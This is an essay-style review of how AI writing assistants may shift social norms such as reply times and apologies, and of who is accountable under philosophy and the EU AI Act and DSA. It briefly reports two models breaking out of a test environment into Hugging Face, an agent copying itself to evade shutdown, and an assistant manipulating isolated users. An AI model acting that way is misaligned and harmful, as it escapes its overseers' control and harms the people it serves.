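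Even without AI, a majority can have too much influence. Suppose one group is twice the size of another and people are ten times as likely to be linked to a member of their own group. The majority's clues then make up 78% of the final consensus, instead of the 67% that its numbers justify. An AI that updates quickly learns from these distorted beliefs and passes the distortion back. If it updates faster than a certain threshold, practically no weighting of the two groups' data does better than having no AI across every situation the model considers. Such weightings do exist if the AI updates slowly enough.

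The two models lead to different conclusions about how fast an AI should update because they assume different sources of information. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people keep getting new experience from a changing environment, so an outdated picture is a hindrance. In the economists' model, no new information arrives after the start, so quick updates mostly feed back beliefs that the AI has already influenced. Neither result settles how fast a real assistant should update, but the comparison suggests that its memory of one user should update quickly, while a model shared by everyone should be slower to treat current opinion as new evidence.

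Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local ones, each trained on the group that knows most about a topic. In their model, local AIs always improve learning, and replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. An assistant that learned reply norms separately from the ward and the researchers should therefore serve both groups better than one that learned from the whole hospital. The result assumes that each group relies most on the AI trained on its own knowledge.

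People may also stop producing the information that an AI learns from. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) reviews a related model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which people who get answers from AI put less effort into learning and shared knowledge collapses. It cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. But it objects that the collapse depends on how readily people cut back their effort, which nobody has measured. Shared knowledge of etiquette could collapse in the same way if new employees asked an assistant how to behave instead of asking each other.

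### Old data preserve variety but can delay change

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained on whichever of its own outputs users prefer, while users' preferences drift towards what it produces. In a test with an image generator and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats dominated instead. Developers can protect variety by mixing in data that AI has not influenced.

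When 90% of the training data in each round came from a fixed, balanced set of real photographs, neither happened and the ten categories stayed roughly equal. The proof that such a mixture always leads to a single outcome applies only when the share of AI output is far below the 10% in this experiment, so the wider claim is supported only by the simulations. In another test, Wei and colleagues chose the photographs to favour four rare categories, and each stayed above its target of 8% even with 67% AI output.

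If this remedy used a fixed archive from before 2022, it would keep an assistant from converging on the phrases it uses most, but it would also keep reintroducing the norms of that time. The archive would act like the developer's values in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, except that it would pull people towards the past. Fresh human data would avoid this, but they are increasingly hard to separate from data that assistants have already influenced.

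### How realistic the models are

Beliefs often stay the same and then change suddenly, rather than moving smoothly towards whatever influences them, as the models of Tomašev and Acemoglu assume. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) found that many people's stated beliefs about an AI's performance did not change at all after feedback, and that a change was more likely when the feedback was further from what they had expected. If norms work similarly, people might ignore a slow drift for months and then adjust all at once. Some people also move away from the AI's position, as happened in 19.3% of cases in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025).

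Smooth models also leave out tipping points. If a change needs a critical mass, an assistant that held back only a few people could prevent it altogether, whereas the equations would predict only a short delay. In other cases, holding them back might make no difference.

Tomašev and colleagues also give everyone the same kind of assistant, but real assistants differ. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a user whose tastes in food changed. A memory system that kept a running summary crossed out old preferences and did better than one that retrieved past records. Such differences raise the average lag, because slow assistants add more to it than fast ones remove. If half the assistants had a λ of 0.05 and half had 0.15, the average λ would still be 0.1, but the average lag at a pull of 0.5 would rise from 24 hours to almost 31.

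The most important assumption is that the environment defines the right direction of change. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful and that holding on to old values can then protect people. Some norms may also have no best value to approach. For example, several waiting times could work equally well, as long as everyone shared the same one.

### Predictions that researchers could check

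The prediction about delay is the easiest to test. A company with many offices could randomly vary how fast the assistants' memories update in each office, and give some offices assistants with no memory of their users. When the company later changed how quickly it wanted staff to reply, researchers could track how quickly employees expected each other to reply. If Tomašev and colleagues are right, offices whose assistants update slowly should take longest to adjust, and heavy users should be furthest behind.

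The same trial could provide a stricter test of the model. The model's steps have no fixed length, so it cannot yet predict whether a delay would last a week or a decade. Researchers could estimate w from how quickly people adjust without an assistant's memory, λ from the stored profiles and α from the remaining difference between offices, then use these estimates to predict how people would respond to a second change. If the predictions failed, that would mean the equations themselves were wrong, not just the estimates.

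Developers could also use stored profiles for an easier check, by surveying users who agreed to take part and comparing their answers with what the assistant had stored. In the model, the gap between a user's values and the assistant's picture of them depends on how fast the assistant updates, but not on how much it influences the user.

Researchers could look for the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe by asking employees what share of their colleagues accept a two-day wait and how sure they are, then comparing the answers with what those colleagues say. If people who use an assistant more become surer without becoming more accurate, double counting is a possible cause. Testing the economists' claim about local AI would require comparing how well a shared assistant and separate ones predict each department's norms.

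Double stagnation would be much harder to detect, because both the people and the institutions they follow would have slowed down. Researchers would have to track policies and employees' expectations for years at many organizations, including some without assistants.

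## Telling harmful drift from legitimate change

The models of slow change assume the environment always moves in the right direction, so any delay counts as a loss. Outside a simulation, people have to judge whether a new norm is an improvement, and knowing that a technology helped bring it about doesn't settle the question. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) gives examples that people still judge very differently. Effective contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, by some estimates, and sex outside marriage went from shameful to widely accepted in many places. Washing machines may have freed women to work outside the home, or they may have raised expectations about clean clothes so much that washing took as long as before.

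Technology helped create the expectation of a prompt reply. Before mobile phones, people who had left the house couldn't be reached and didn't have to explain why. Phones and email removed that excuse, and many workplaces came to expect quick answers and to criticize people who didn't give them. Danaher and Sætra describe such shifts as changes in what people believe to be right, and leave open whether the new beliefs are better.

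A technology can also change a norm by changing what the norm's words cover. Mechanical ventilators kept bodies alive after the brain had stopped working, which raised new questions about organ donation and led to the concept of brain death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* argues that concepts like this one help determine a technology's moral effects. Assistants might similarly change what counts as a "late" reply. People could still agree that a late reply deserves an apology, but "late" could come to mean three days rather than one. Researchers who surveyed people only about apologies would miss the change.

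### Four separate complaints

People who object to a change in a norm may have any of four complaints in mind. Each can arise without the others.

| Complaint | A case that raises only this complaint |
|---|---|
| Something other than reasons moved people | After an open debate, an office votes to stop apologizing for late replies. It sets its assistant to leave apologies out of drafts, so that the habit fades without anyone thinking about it. |
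| Nobody agreed to the change | Thousands of people separately find good reasons to reply more slowly. A better norm emerges that no one proposed. |
| Too few actors decided it | One developer picks a considerate habit to promote worldwide. It explains the case for the habit to every user, and they all freely agree. |
| The new norm is worse | After a fair debate, everyone in an office votes to expect replies at weekends. Within a year, the parents of small children are exhausted. |

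The complaint about reasons is more plausible if it is limited to influences that mislead people or that they would reject once they noticed them. Taken literally, it would apply to nearly all manners, because people learn most of them by copying. Few people would mind learning that a chatbot had led them to say "mug" instead of "cup". They would have more cause to object if AI-edited messages had convinced them that their colleagues were more relaxed about late replies than they were.

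Lack of consent doesn't by itself distinguish harmful drift from legitimate change. Sunstein (1996), in *Social Norms and Social Roles*, points out that people don't usually choose their norms and have little power to change them alone. Nobody consented to the expectation of quick email replies, for example. It therefore matters more whether people can notice a change, object to it and reverse it. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, argue that assistants make this harder. Rival newspapers can publicly challenge a slanted story, but conversations with an assistant are private, so users have no common place to discover that they have all heard the same thing.

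The same paper states the complaint about too few actors most clearly, calling it "normative centralization". It focuses mainly on governments that buy AI systems from foreign companies and import the developer's values along with the software. A model can behave exactly as its developer intended and still impose norms that the buyer's citizens never chose. The effect is greatest where the buyer lacks the skill or authority to change the defaults, which is probably true of most offices too.

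It can take years to find out whether a new norm is worse. Danaher and Sætra suggest that technologies may tend to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice and increase the later ones, as cars and planes did before people understood their effect on the climate. A paper that van de Poel co-wrote treats moral uncertainty as part of what makes a new technology disruptive, and uses the early pregnancy test as one of its cases. Asking people doesn't fully resolve the uncertainty, because a norm also shapes what people want. If 70% of staff oppose two-day waits, and 70% favour them after the norm changes, neither poll is a neutral judgement of the change. Effects that don't depend on opinion, such as stalled work or lost sleep, are better evidence.

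The objections about reasons and consent carry little weight on their own, since most ordinary changes in manners would be open to both. They become serious when only a few actors made the decision. If a norm spreads unnoticed through millions of separate choices, people will resist it in different places and for different reasons, but a default set by a single developer meets no such resistance unless somebody notices it.

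### The argument from unavoidable influence

A developer accused of deciding too much could reply that it has no alternative. The argument has four steps:

1. Every assistant must have defaults.
2. Defaults used by very many people affect norms.
3. Therefore, no assistant can be neutral about norms.
4. Therefore, developers should choose good norms and promote them on purpose.

Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, made a similar argument about technology in general. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, and a plastic cup encourages people to throw it away. Since technologies always influence what people do, Verbeek concluded, "we had better try to give this influence a desirable form".

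Some of an assistant's defaults exert much less pressure on social norms than others. An assistant that writes a late reply from scratch has to either include an apology or leave it out. It could ask the user which they prefer, though asking suggests that an apology may be optional. It could also match existing practice. If 60% of people apologize for a two-day delay and 60% of drafts do so, the assistant won't change the overall rate, though many users will get a draft that doesn't suit them. When an assistant edits an existing message, it can keep the writer's tone.

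The second step is too strong. There is good evidence that defaults change wording, but much less that they change what people expect of each other. It is also hard to foresee how a default will affect norms. Verbeek notes that inventors developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, and that revolving doors, meant to keep out draughts, also kept out people in wheelchairs. Similarly, the developers whose models overused "delve" can hardly have expected readers to start distrusting writers who used it. It would be safer to say that some defaults affect norms, often in ways nobody predicted.

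The third step depends on what "neutral" means. An assistant probably can't avoid having any effect at all, but it can be more or less neutral in the sense of not favouring one side of a dispute, and tests like the audit of Grok can measure this. Leibo and colleagues doubt that any account of the facts could seem neutral to every interest group, but they think a developer can find a compromise that a limited number of groups accept.

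The last step is the weakest. A teacher can't avoid influencing how pupils speak, but that is no reason to replace their accents. When influence is unavoidable, the developer has a reason to pay attention to it, and could make it smaller, vary its direction or let other people decide.

A developer's influence on a norm is also stronger when the developer sets out to change it. Accidental defaults may differ from one model to the next, so their effects may partly cancel out, as random errors did in the retraining example. A developer with a goal would keep pushing in one direction, measure the results and adjust whatever wasn't working.

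Still, developers can't ignore effects they could have foreseen. Verbeek was responding to a Dutch debate about the philosopher Hans Achterhuis's proposal to build moral demands into objects, such as showerheads that save water. Critics said this would take away people's freedom and let designers settle questions that belong to politics. Verbeek answered the first objection by saying that laws limit freedom too, and that few people would protest a speed bump on a street where children play.

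Verbeek partly accepted the second objection, since products, unlike laws, aren't made democratically. But designers still influence people when they ignore that influence, and then nobody else has any say in it. Verbeek therefore proposed bringing users, pressure groups and companies into the design process to anticipate how a product would change people's behaviour, though he admitted that they would not foresee everything.

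Most users never notice an assistant's defaults, so they can't complain about them the way drivers can complain to the council about a speed bump. FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology* mentions two common proposals for this kind of problem: letting people opt out and being completely open about the influences in a design. Both would help, but they aren't enough, because warning people about biased autocomplete suggestions did not stop the suggestions from shifting their opinions, and someone who opts out still reads messages from people who haven't.

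The argument does support the more modest conclusion that developers should find out which norms their defaults affect and choose those defaults deliberately, with help from outsiders. Choosing a default is different from choosing a norm. For instance, a developer could include an apology by default because users find it easier to delete one than to write one, and then check that recipients' expectations haven't changed.

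### Governments that change norms on purpose

Sunstein defends deliberate norm change by governments. Like the argument above, his defence starts from the claim that influence is unavoidable, because governments affect norms whatever they do, even by maintaining a market economy. But he adds that people are often stuck with norms most of them dislike. Hockey players may want to wear helmets but go without because wearing one looks cowardly. If the rules require helmets, everyone can wear one without seeming afraid. Employees who would like to ignore messages at night are in a similar position, and Danaher and Sætra note that some countries have made it illegal for employers to expect replies outside working hours.

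Governments have tools ranging from information and persuasion to taxes, restrictions and bans. Sunstein sees no objection in principle to correcting false beliefs, even when this changes a norm. Persuasion goes further, but he finds it hard to rule out if the norms are bad, individuals can't change them and the government is under democratic control.

Leibo and colleagues are uneasy about applying this to assistants. They imagine a law requiring every language model to teach people to be more polite and to rebuke them when they aren't. This seems "relatively dystopian" to them, but they acknowledge that other societies might not mind and that their own society's norms shape their reaction. They also suggest looking for ways to make such interference harder.

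Sunstein's *Social Norms and Social Roles* is more permissive than they suggest. They read Sunstein as approving norm campaigns only when nobody loses, but he says such changes usually do create losers, including people who dislike helmets and seatbelts no matter how many others wear them. A change is easy to justify when nearly everyone wants it. When only a small majority does, Sunstein says, the answer depends on a larger question in political theory, which he doesn't try to settle in the essay.

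The politeness law would probably fail some of Sunstein's other tests anyway. A government should not act if its campaign is likely to be futile or to backfire, and people might resent constant correction by a machine. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, likewise concluded that governments have limited ability to promote or suppress norms, because the effects are hard to predict. The law would also be harder to ignore than a poster campaign, because it would work inside private conversations.

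A developer can't simply use Sunstein's defence, because users can't vote its managers out. It might instead compare itself to the religious, environmental and civil rights groups that Sunstein credits with changing norms from below. For example, a campaign against smoking among African Americans put up posters in Harlem that showed a skeleton resembling the Marlboro man lighting a cigarette for a black child. The share of black teenagers who smoked fell to about a quarter of its level a decade earlier, while the share of white teenagers hardly changed. Sunstein thinks changing norms were part of the reason, but adds that the same poster would have meant something very different coming from state officials. People could see who was behind the campaign and what it wanted, which they can't do when a developer changes norms through the wording of its users' own messages.

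### Models run by communities

Leibo and colleagues would rather let communities and app makers shape their own assistants. A company would supply a general model, and others would copy and adapt it for a comedy club, a kindergarten or an online forum. Each copy would keep learning from the people who used it. Users would be told about any norm that someone had built in on purpose. The proposal draws on work by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers and other groups manage shared resources, such as irrigation, without privatizing them or handing them to the state.

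This is a direct answer to the complaint that too few actors decide. A hospital ward and a group of researchers could each have an assistant that knew how quickly their members should reply. But it leaves several problems, most of which Leibo and colleagues raise themselves:

- **Effort.** Everyone benefits from a well-trained assistant, so each member has a reason to leave the work of correcting it to somebody else. A few active members could end up setting the norms for the rest.
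- **Exit.** Competition between communities works only if people can leave. Someone who dislikes the office assistant is unlikely to change jobs over it.
- **Extremism.** A social network could instruct its copy to deny the Holocaust. Leibo and colleagues say there is no single answer to whether the original developer should prevent this.
- **Contact.** Communities write to each other. If the ward's assistant treats an hour's silence as rude and the researchers' assistant treats it as normal, separate models won't settle which norm applies between them.

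The last two problems require some rules that hold for everyone.

### A shared minimum

Leibo and colleagues allow for such rules. In their scheme, the company that supplies the general model remains responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities decide the rest. Sunstein similarly holds that efforts to change norms must not invade people's rights or treat members of racial minorities as second-class citizens.

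A minimum standard for all communities is easiest to justify where a norm affects people who can't leave a community or never joined it. A community may decide how its members tease each other, but it has no comparable claim to decide whether its assistant helps them threaten a stranger. The main objection is that someone has to write the standard, which again raises the concern that too few actors set norms. A developer could also keep adding to the standard until communities had little left to decide.

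Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a partial answer, which is to have representative samples of the public draft a model's principles. In earlier research, models built this way did about as well on safety measures as those based on a developer's own principles, and showed less bias. The paper recommends that each society draft its own principles, since societies may legitimately reach different conclusions. A rule that many separate groups adopted would have a better claim to bind everyone than one that a single company wrote.

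A minimum standard is also easier to defend when it limits what the assistant does than when it is meant to reform the user. Refusing to write a threat leaves people's other habits alone, unlike lecturing them on courtesy after every blunt message.

### Discouraging slurs

An assistant might decline to write a slur and suggest another word. If the user wants to insult a neighbour, the refusal protects someone outside the conversation, and a shared minimum could reasonably require it. But a word that is an insult from a stranger can be a sign of affection between friends. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which software often rated posts by drag queens as highly toxic because they playfully used words that are offensive in other contexts. In another study, both software and human moderators flagged posts in African American English more often than other posts.

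An assistant that discouraged reclaimed slurs everywhere would press the communities that reclaimed these words to give them up, without consulting those communities. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), Sunstein argues that lawmakers should not enact a law with bad consequences, even if it makes a noble statement. By the same reasoning, a refusal meant to show respect for a group is a mistake if it mainly silences members of that group.

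The assistant would do better with information about who is talking to whom, but collecting users' race or sexuality would endanger their privacy and could lead to discrimination. A forum's own assistant needs to ask less, because people chose the setting when they joined. A general-purpose assistant could ask what a message is for and refuse only if the message would demean someone.

### Correcting a belief about what others approve of

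If an assistant had told the landlords in Oregon how many others were actually willing to rent to unmarried couples, the norm against it might have ended quickly. The landlords would not have agreed to this change beforehand, and one company might have informed them all. Still, it is hard to see what they could complain about, because they would have changed their behaviour for a good reason and anyone could have checked the figure by asking other landlords.

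The figure has to be accurate for the people concerned, and it may not stay accurate, because reporting it can change what it measures, as in the example of the relaxed offices. An assistant should therefore say when and where a survey took place, and not present its own estimate as fact.

Correcting a false belief can also weaken a useful norm. Suppose the nurses on a ward think 90% of their colleagues would disapprove of leaving an urgent message until after a break, but the real figure is 60%. If they learned this, some might take longer to answer, and patients could suffer. The new norm would be worse even though nobody had misled anyone. Hiding the figure would preserve the norm by leaving the nurses with a false belief, which they could fairly resent if they found out. An assistant could instead give the true figure and explain how delay affects patients, which is a reason to answer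 promptly whatever other nurses think.

A developer could still steer people with true statements by choosing which errors to correct. If its assistant readily told users that others were more relaxed than they thought, but seldom that others were stricter, users would drift in one direction. Auditors could test for this by presenting the assistant with equally large errors in both directions.

### Softening blunt speech

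Suppose an engineer on a team that prides itself on frankness writes, "This design is wrong. Start again." The AI assistant changes it to "This is a promising start, though you may want to revisit a few choices." The reader takes this as approval and goes ahead with the faulty design. All four complaints apply if the writer didn't notice the change, the team never asked for it, a developer outside the team set the default, and the team gets worse at catching mistakes.

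However, the blunt norm may not suit everyone on the team. Junior engineers might keep quiet for fear of a harsh reply, and not ask for gentler treatment because asking would look weak. Like the hockey players, they would be stuck with a norm they dislike, and a softer default could free them from it.

That doesn't mean the developer should decide for them. A team of 20 can hold an anonymous vote, and it may find a compromise, such as staying blunt about designs but not about people. A country that values plain speaking can't settle the matter in a meeting, so there the assistant should leave the writer's tone alone unless asked to change it. It could still point out that a foreign reader might find a message harsh, and the writer could then decide whether to soften it.

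### Holding on to older norms while rights erode

Sunstein imagines a society in which refusing to let officials into one's home is a sign of courage and independence. Someone proposes to recast refusal as an unpatriotic unwillingness to help fight crime, and to require everyone to open their doors. If people have a right to keep officials out, Sunstein would reject the proposal even if it reduced crime.

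Suppose such a campaign succeeds, and most people come to see refusal as suspicious. A norm-tracking assistant would learn this from its users and might advise them to open the door to avoid trouble with the neighbours. An assistant that kept to the older norm would still treat refusal as normal. The second assistant looks worse if we consider only how the influence came about, because a few people at one company would be working against a norm that most of the public now holds. Anyone who values the right to refuse would still prefer the second assistant. Judging the influence by procedure alone, without asking whether the new norm is worse, would therefore give the wrong answer here.

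But an assistant that always favoured older norms would also protect bad ones. Leibo and colleagues mention Rosa Parks as someone who deliberately broke a norm to weaken it. An assistant that followed her city's established norms would have advised her to give up her bus seat. A commitment to equal treatment and to privacy at home distinguishes the two cases, but the age of a norm doesn't.

People disagree about rights too, so a developer would still need a defensible way to choose which ones to protect. It could draw up a short list with people from outside the company and publish it before any dispute arose, which would make the list harder to bend to suit a government or the company's own interests. The assistant could also separate facts from advice. It could tell a user that most people now open the door, that the law still allows them to refuse, and what might happen if they refuse.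 If the law no longer allowed refusal, the assistant would have to say so, because the user would face the penalty.

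## Who is accountable for a shift no one intended

Suppose a developer retrains its assistant to write shorter drafts, and as a result its drafts of late replies no longer open with an apology. A software company builds the new model into its email program, which ten million office workers use. Before the change, 70% of them thought their colleagues expected an apology after a three-day delay. Two years later, only 50% think so. Researchers compare offices that got the model at different times and attribute 12 points of the 20-point drop to the assistant. People who still expect an apology feel snubbed more often, although nobody at either company wanted that.

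"Accountable" can mean at least five things here, and a party may be accountable in one sense but not in another.

| Sense | When it applies | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the shift | The norm would have moved less without the party's actions | The developer, the email company and the users all contributed |
| Deserving blame | The party could have known better and acted differently | Doubtful at first, but more plausible once the developer knows |
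| Owing an explanation | The party made a decision that affects others, or knows how it came about | Mainly the developer |
| Being legally liable | A law covers the harm and someone can enforce it | Probably nobody |
| Having a duty to act from now on | The party can help monitor or correct the effect | The developer above all, but not only the developer |

A doctor who harms a patient by prescribing a drug with an unknown side effect doesn't deserve blame, but still has to tell the patient what happened and stop prescribing the drug.

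### The argument that nobody is accountable

The developer could defend itself with four claims:

1. Each draft is harmless. A late reply without an apology is brusque at worst.
2. The effect is collective. It took a vast number of messages to move the norm, so no single act did it.
3. No party controls the whole process.
4. Nobody could have foreseen the result.

Nearly every draft is harmless on its own. But Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that outputs can each be safe and still do damage together. In their example, people use AI to send a government agency so many acceptable comments on a proposed rule that its staff can't process them. A safety test applied to one answer at a time would pass every comment, and every unapologetic email too. That wouldn't show that the decision to change all the drafts was harmless.

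The developer caused the shift with a single act, retraining the assistant, but no single act by a user caused it. Without the retraining, the drafts would still have included apologies. If each of the ten million workers sends two late replies a week, together they send about a billion a year, but each sends only about 100, so the norm would have moved just as far without any one of them.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome. He called this the "problem of many hands". He proposed judging each official's own contribution and excusing them to the extent that they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The involvement of other people was not in itself an excuse. The developer can restore the apology, the email company can add a line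 to the model's instructions, and a user can type "sorry", so by Thompson's standard each can be held accountable for the part they control, even though nobody controls the whole process.

Tracing a fault to the right party can still be hard. Leibo and colleagues note in their work on AI personhood that a system may combine one company's base model with another's fine-tuning and a third's data. They compare assigning responsibility to a problem in machine learning, where an error signal is useful only if it reaches the part that needs adjusting. If responsibility doesn't reach the right company, each could wait for the others to act.

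Andreas Matthias gave the best-known defence of the claim about foresight in a 2004 paper on the "responsibility gap". He argued that a machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways its maker could not predict and its operator cannot control, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. This argument only partly fits the apology case, because the model's training is finished before release and the developer can count the apologies in its drafts. But the developer can't easily predict how people will respond to years of such drafts.

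Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often have turned up in podcasts, so a developer can hardly claim it had no idea that defaults spread. It could still fairly say that it did not expect this default to change what colleagues expect of each other. But that excuse no longer holds once the researchers publish their results, because keeping the default is then a choice. Leibo and colleagues also warn that owners of AI agents may claim they lacked control or foresight when something goes wrong, while they keep the profits and others bear the risk.

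The argument therefore works best as a defence against blame, and only for the early period. It does little to remove the duties to explain and to act, because those duties don't depend on having done wrong.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that some duties don't depend on fault. One of her main examples is clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers, brands, factory owners and governments all take part in a system that harms workers, though many of them break no rule. Young distinguished liability, which assigns blame for past wrongs, from a shared responsibility to change the system, which falls on everyone who takes part in it. Each participant's share of that responsibility depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to act with others.

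Young was writing about structural injustice, in which ordinary practices systematically disadvantage some groups. A decline in apologizing isn't in itself an injustice, though it would come closer if managers stopped apologizing and still expected junior staff to do it. When everyone shares a responsibility, it can also happen that no one acts on it. In a foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that people who keep neglecting such a responsibility eventually deserve blame. That seems right for a developer that has seen the evidence and does nothing.

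### One default and five parties

Thompson's excuses and Young's criteria suggest asking what each party knew, what it could control and what it gained.

| Party | Knew | Could control | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That drafts were getting shorter, and could have counted the apologies | The default for everyone | Revenue and satisfied users |
| Deployer (the email company) | What its customers complained about, but perhaps not why the drafts had changed | Its instructions to the model and its choice of supplier | Subscriptions |
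| Raters | Which of two drafts they preferred | One comparison at a time | Pay for the task |
| Users | What their own message said, if they read it | Their own messages | A few seconds per email |
| State | Little, until somebody measured the shift | Legal duties, research funding and access to data | Little directly |

The developer knew the most, controlled the most and probably gained the most, so it owes the fullest explanation. It may not have to bring the apology back, because many people may prefer the new norm, but it should at least find out what effect the default has, tell those affected and make the default easy to change.

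The email company had less to do with the original change, but it knows its customers better and can offer each office a setting. A company that both trains the model and runs the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can't pass questions on to a supplier.

Raters helped cause the shift but bear almost no responsibility for it. The developer asked them which draft they preferred, and they chose the shorter one. Only the developer could see that thousands of such choices were removing apologies from people's email.

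Users are the most disputed case. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that blaming individuals for structural harms is unfair and lets companies and governments avoid responsibility. They compare it to treating climate change as a matter of personal lifestyle, and object to disclaimers that leave users to catch a product's mistakes. They also cite research on climate debates suggesting that individual and structural responsibility compete for limited public attention. Young would give users a share of responsibility, but mostly one they act on collectively, for example by agreeing on a practice with their team or complaining to the supplier together. This is compatible with the view of Maitra and colleagues, who value collective restraint and don't excuse individual misuse. A user who knows that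 a colleague feels slighted still owes that colleague an apology, regardless of what the assistant drafted.

The state didn't cause the shift, but only the state can force a company to disclose what it knows. That gives it a duty to make such shifts visible, which is a much smaller role than deciding how people should apologize.

### Could the AI itself be the target?

Leibo and colleagues suggest that societies could treat some AI agents as legal persons that a court can sanction. Their precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself when it causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The court can then seize and sell the ship. A court might similarly take an AI agent's funds or stop its software from running.

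They list four purposes of such sanctions: to deter others, satisfy people's wish for justice, take a faulty system out of use, and reform it. None is a good reason to sanction the assistant in the apology case. It has no money or property to lose, so a penalty would not deter it, and anger at it would be misdirected, because people set its default. Only its developer can withdraw or retrain it, so a regulator would have to deal with the developer anyway.

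Legal personhood for the assistant could even protect the developer. Leibo and colleagues mention the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that slave owners could grant to slaves for doing business, which capped the owner's liability at its value. They suggest a modern version, in which AI agents would need registered capital or insurance. That could help a restaurant recover the cost of an agent's broken booking. But a slow change in manners has no obvious claimant, and a cap would only give the developer less reason to look for such effects.

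The proposal makes more sense for an agent without an owner. An agent might keep cancelling restaurant reservations for its clients after the person who ran it has died. A court would then need some way to cut it off. Leibo and colleagues warn that even this could fail if the agent can copy itself and return under a new identity.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and anyone who uses a system professionally a "deployer". In the apology case, an employer whose staff use the email program is therefore a deployer too. People who use an assistant for purely personal messages have no deployer duties, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*.

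Article 5 of the Act bans certain kinds of manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions, all of which have to hold:

- Someone markets the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
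- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
- There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The apology default meets the first condition and probably none of the others. Users can see that a draft contains no apology and can still decide whether to add one. A shift that slightly annoys millions of people also would not count as significant harm. Regulators may consider scale, cumulative effects and reversibility when they judge significance, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effect on individuals must still be significant in each case.

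Lawyers disagree about whether the ban requires intent. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that it applies even without intent to manipulate, and DLA Piper (2025) reads the draft guidelines the same way on deception. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) takes the guidelines to mean that, for purposefully manipulative techniques, the provider or deployer must intend significant harm. The Act refers to the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, which favours the broader reading. Even on that reading, the Future of Privacy Forum notes an exception for incidental results if the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them.

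The ban could still cover other kinds of influence. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a general-purpose chatbot that uses manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, and the Commission expects its provider to build in safeguards before release. An assistant that flattered isolated users into cutting off their families might qualify. Under the guidelines, other EU and national laws govern compensation for any damage.

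### Systemic risk under the AI Act

Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They should also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

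Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that these duties cover even the political biases they found in AI edits. The Act's examples of systemic risk include illegal, false and discriminatory content, and an edit that makes a post slightly more favourable to gun control is none of these. Developers must document how they tested a model, but it is unclear whether they must test for such biases or disclose them. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems apply to AI intended to influence votes, which is not the stated purpose of a writing assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that there is a "severe accountability gap" and that biasing users' texts in this way is "still legal". A change in how people apologize is even further from the Act's examples of systemic risk.

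Their description of the Act as not yet in force is out of date. The Commission's AI Office has enforced the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers make existing duties easier to enforce but don't extend them to everyday manners.

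The regulator may also struggle to notice gradual effects. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A company is unlikely to disclose a decline in apologies if it hasn't counted them.

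The Act's transparency rules don't help the recipients of these emails much either. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, but a colleague's late reply written with AI needs no label. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that the duty to visibly label AI-written text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and that it lapses if a person reviews the text and takes editorial responsibility for it.

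### Which assistants the Digital Services Act covers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under these rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

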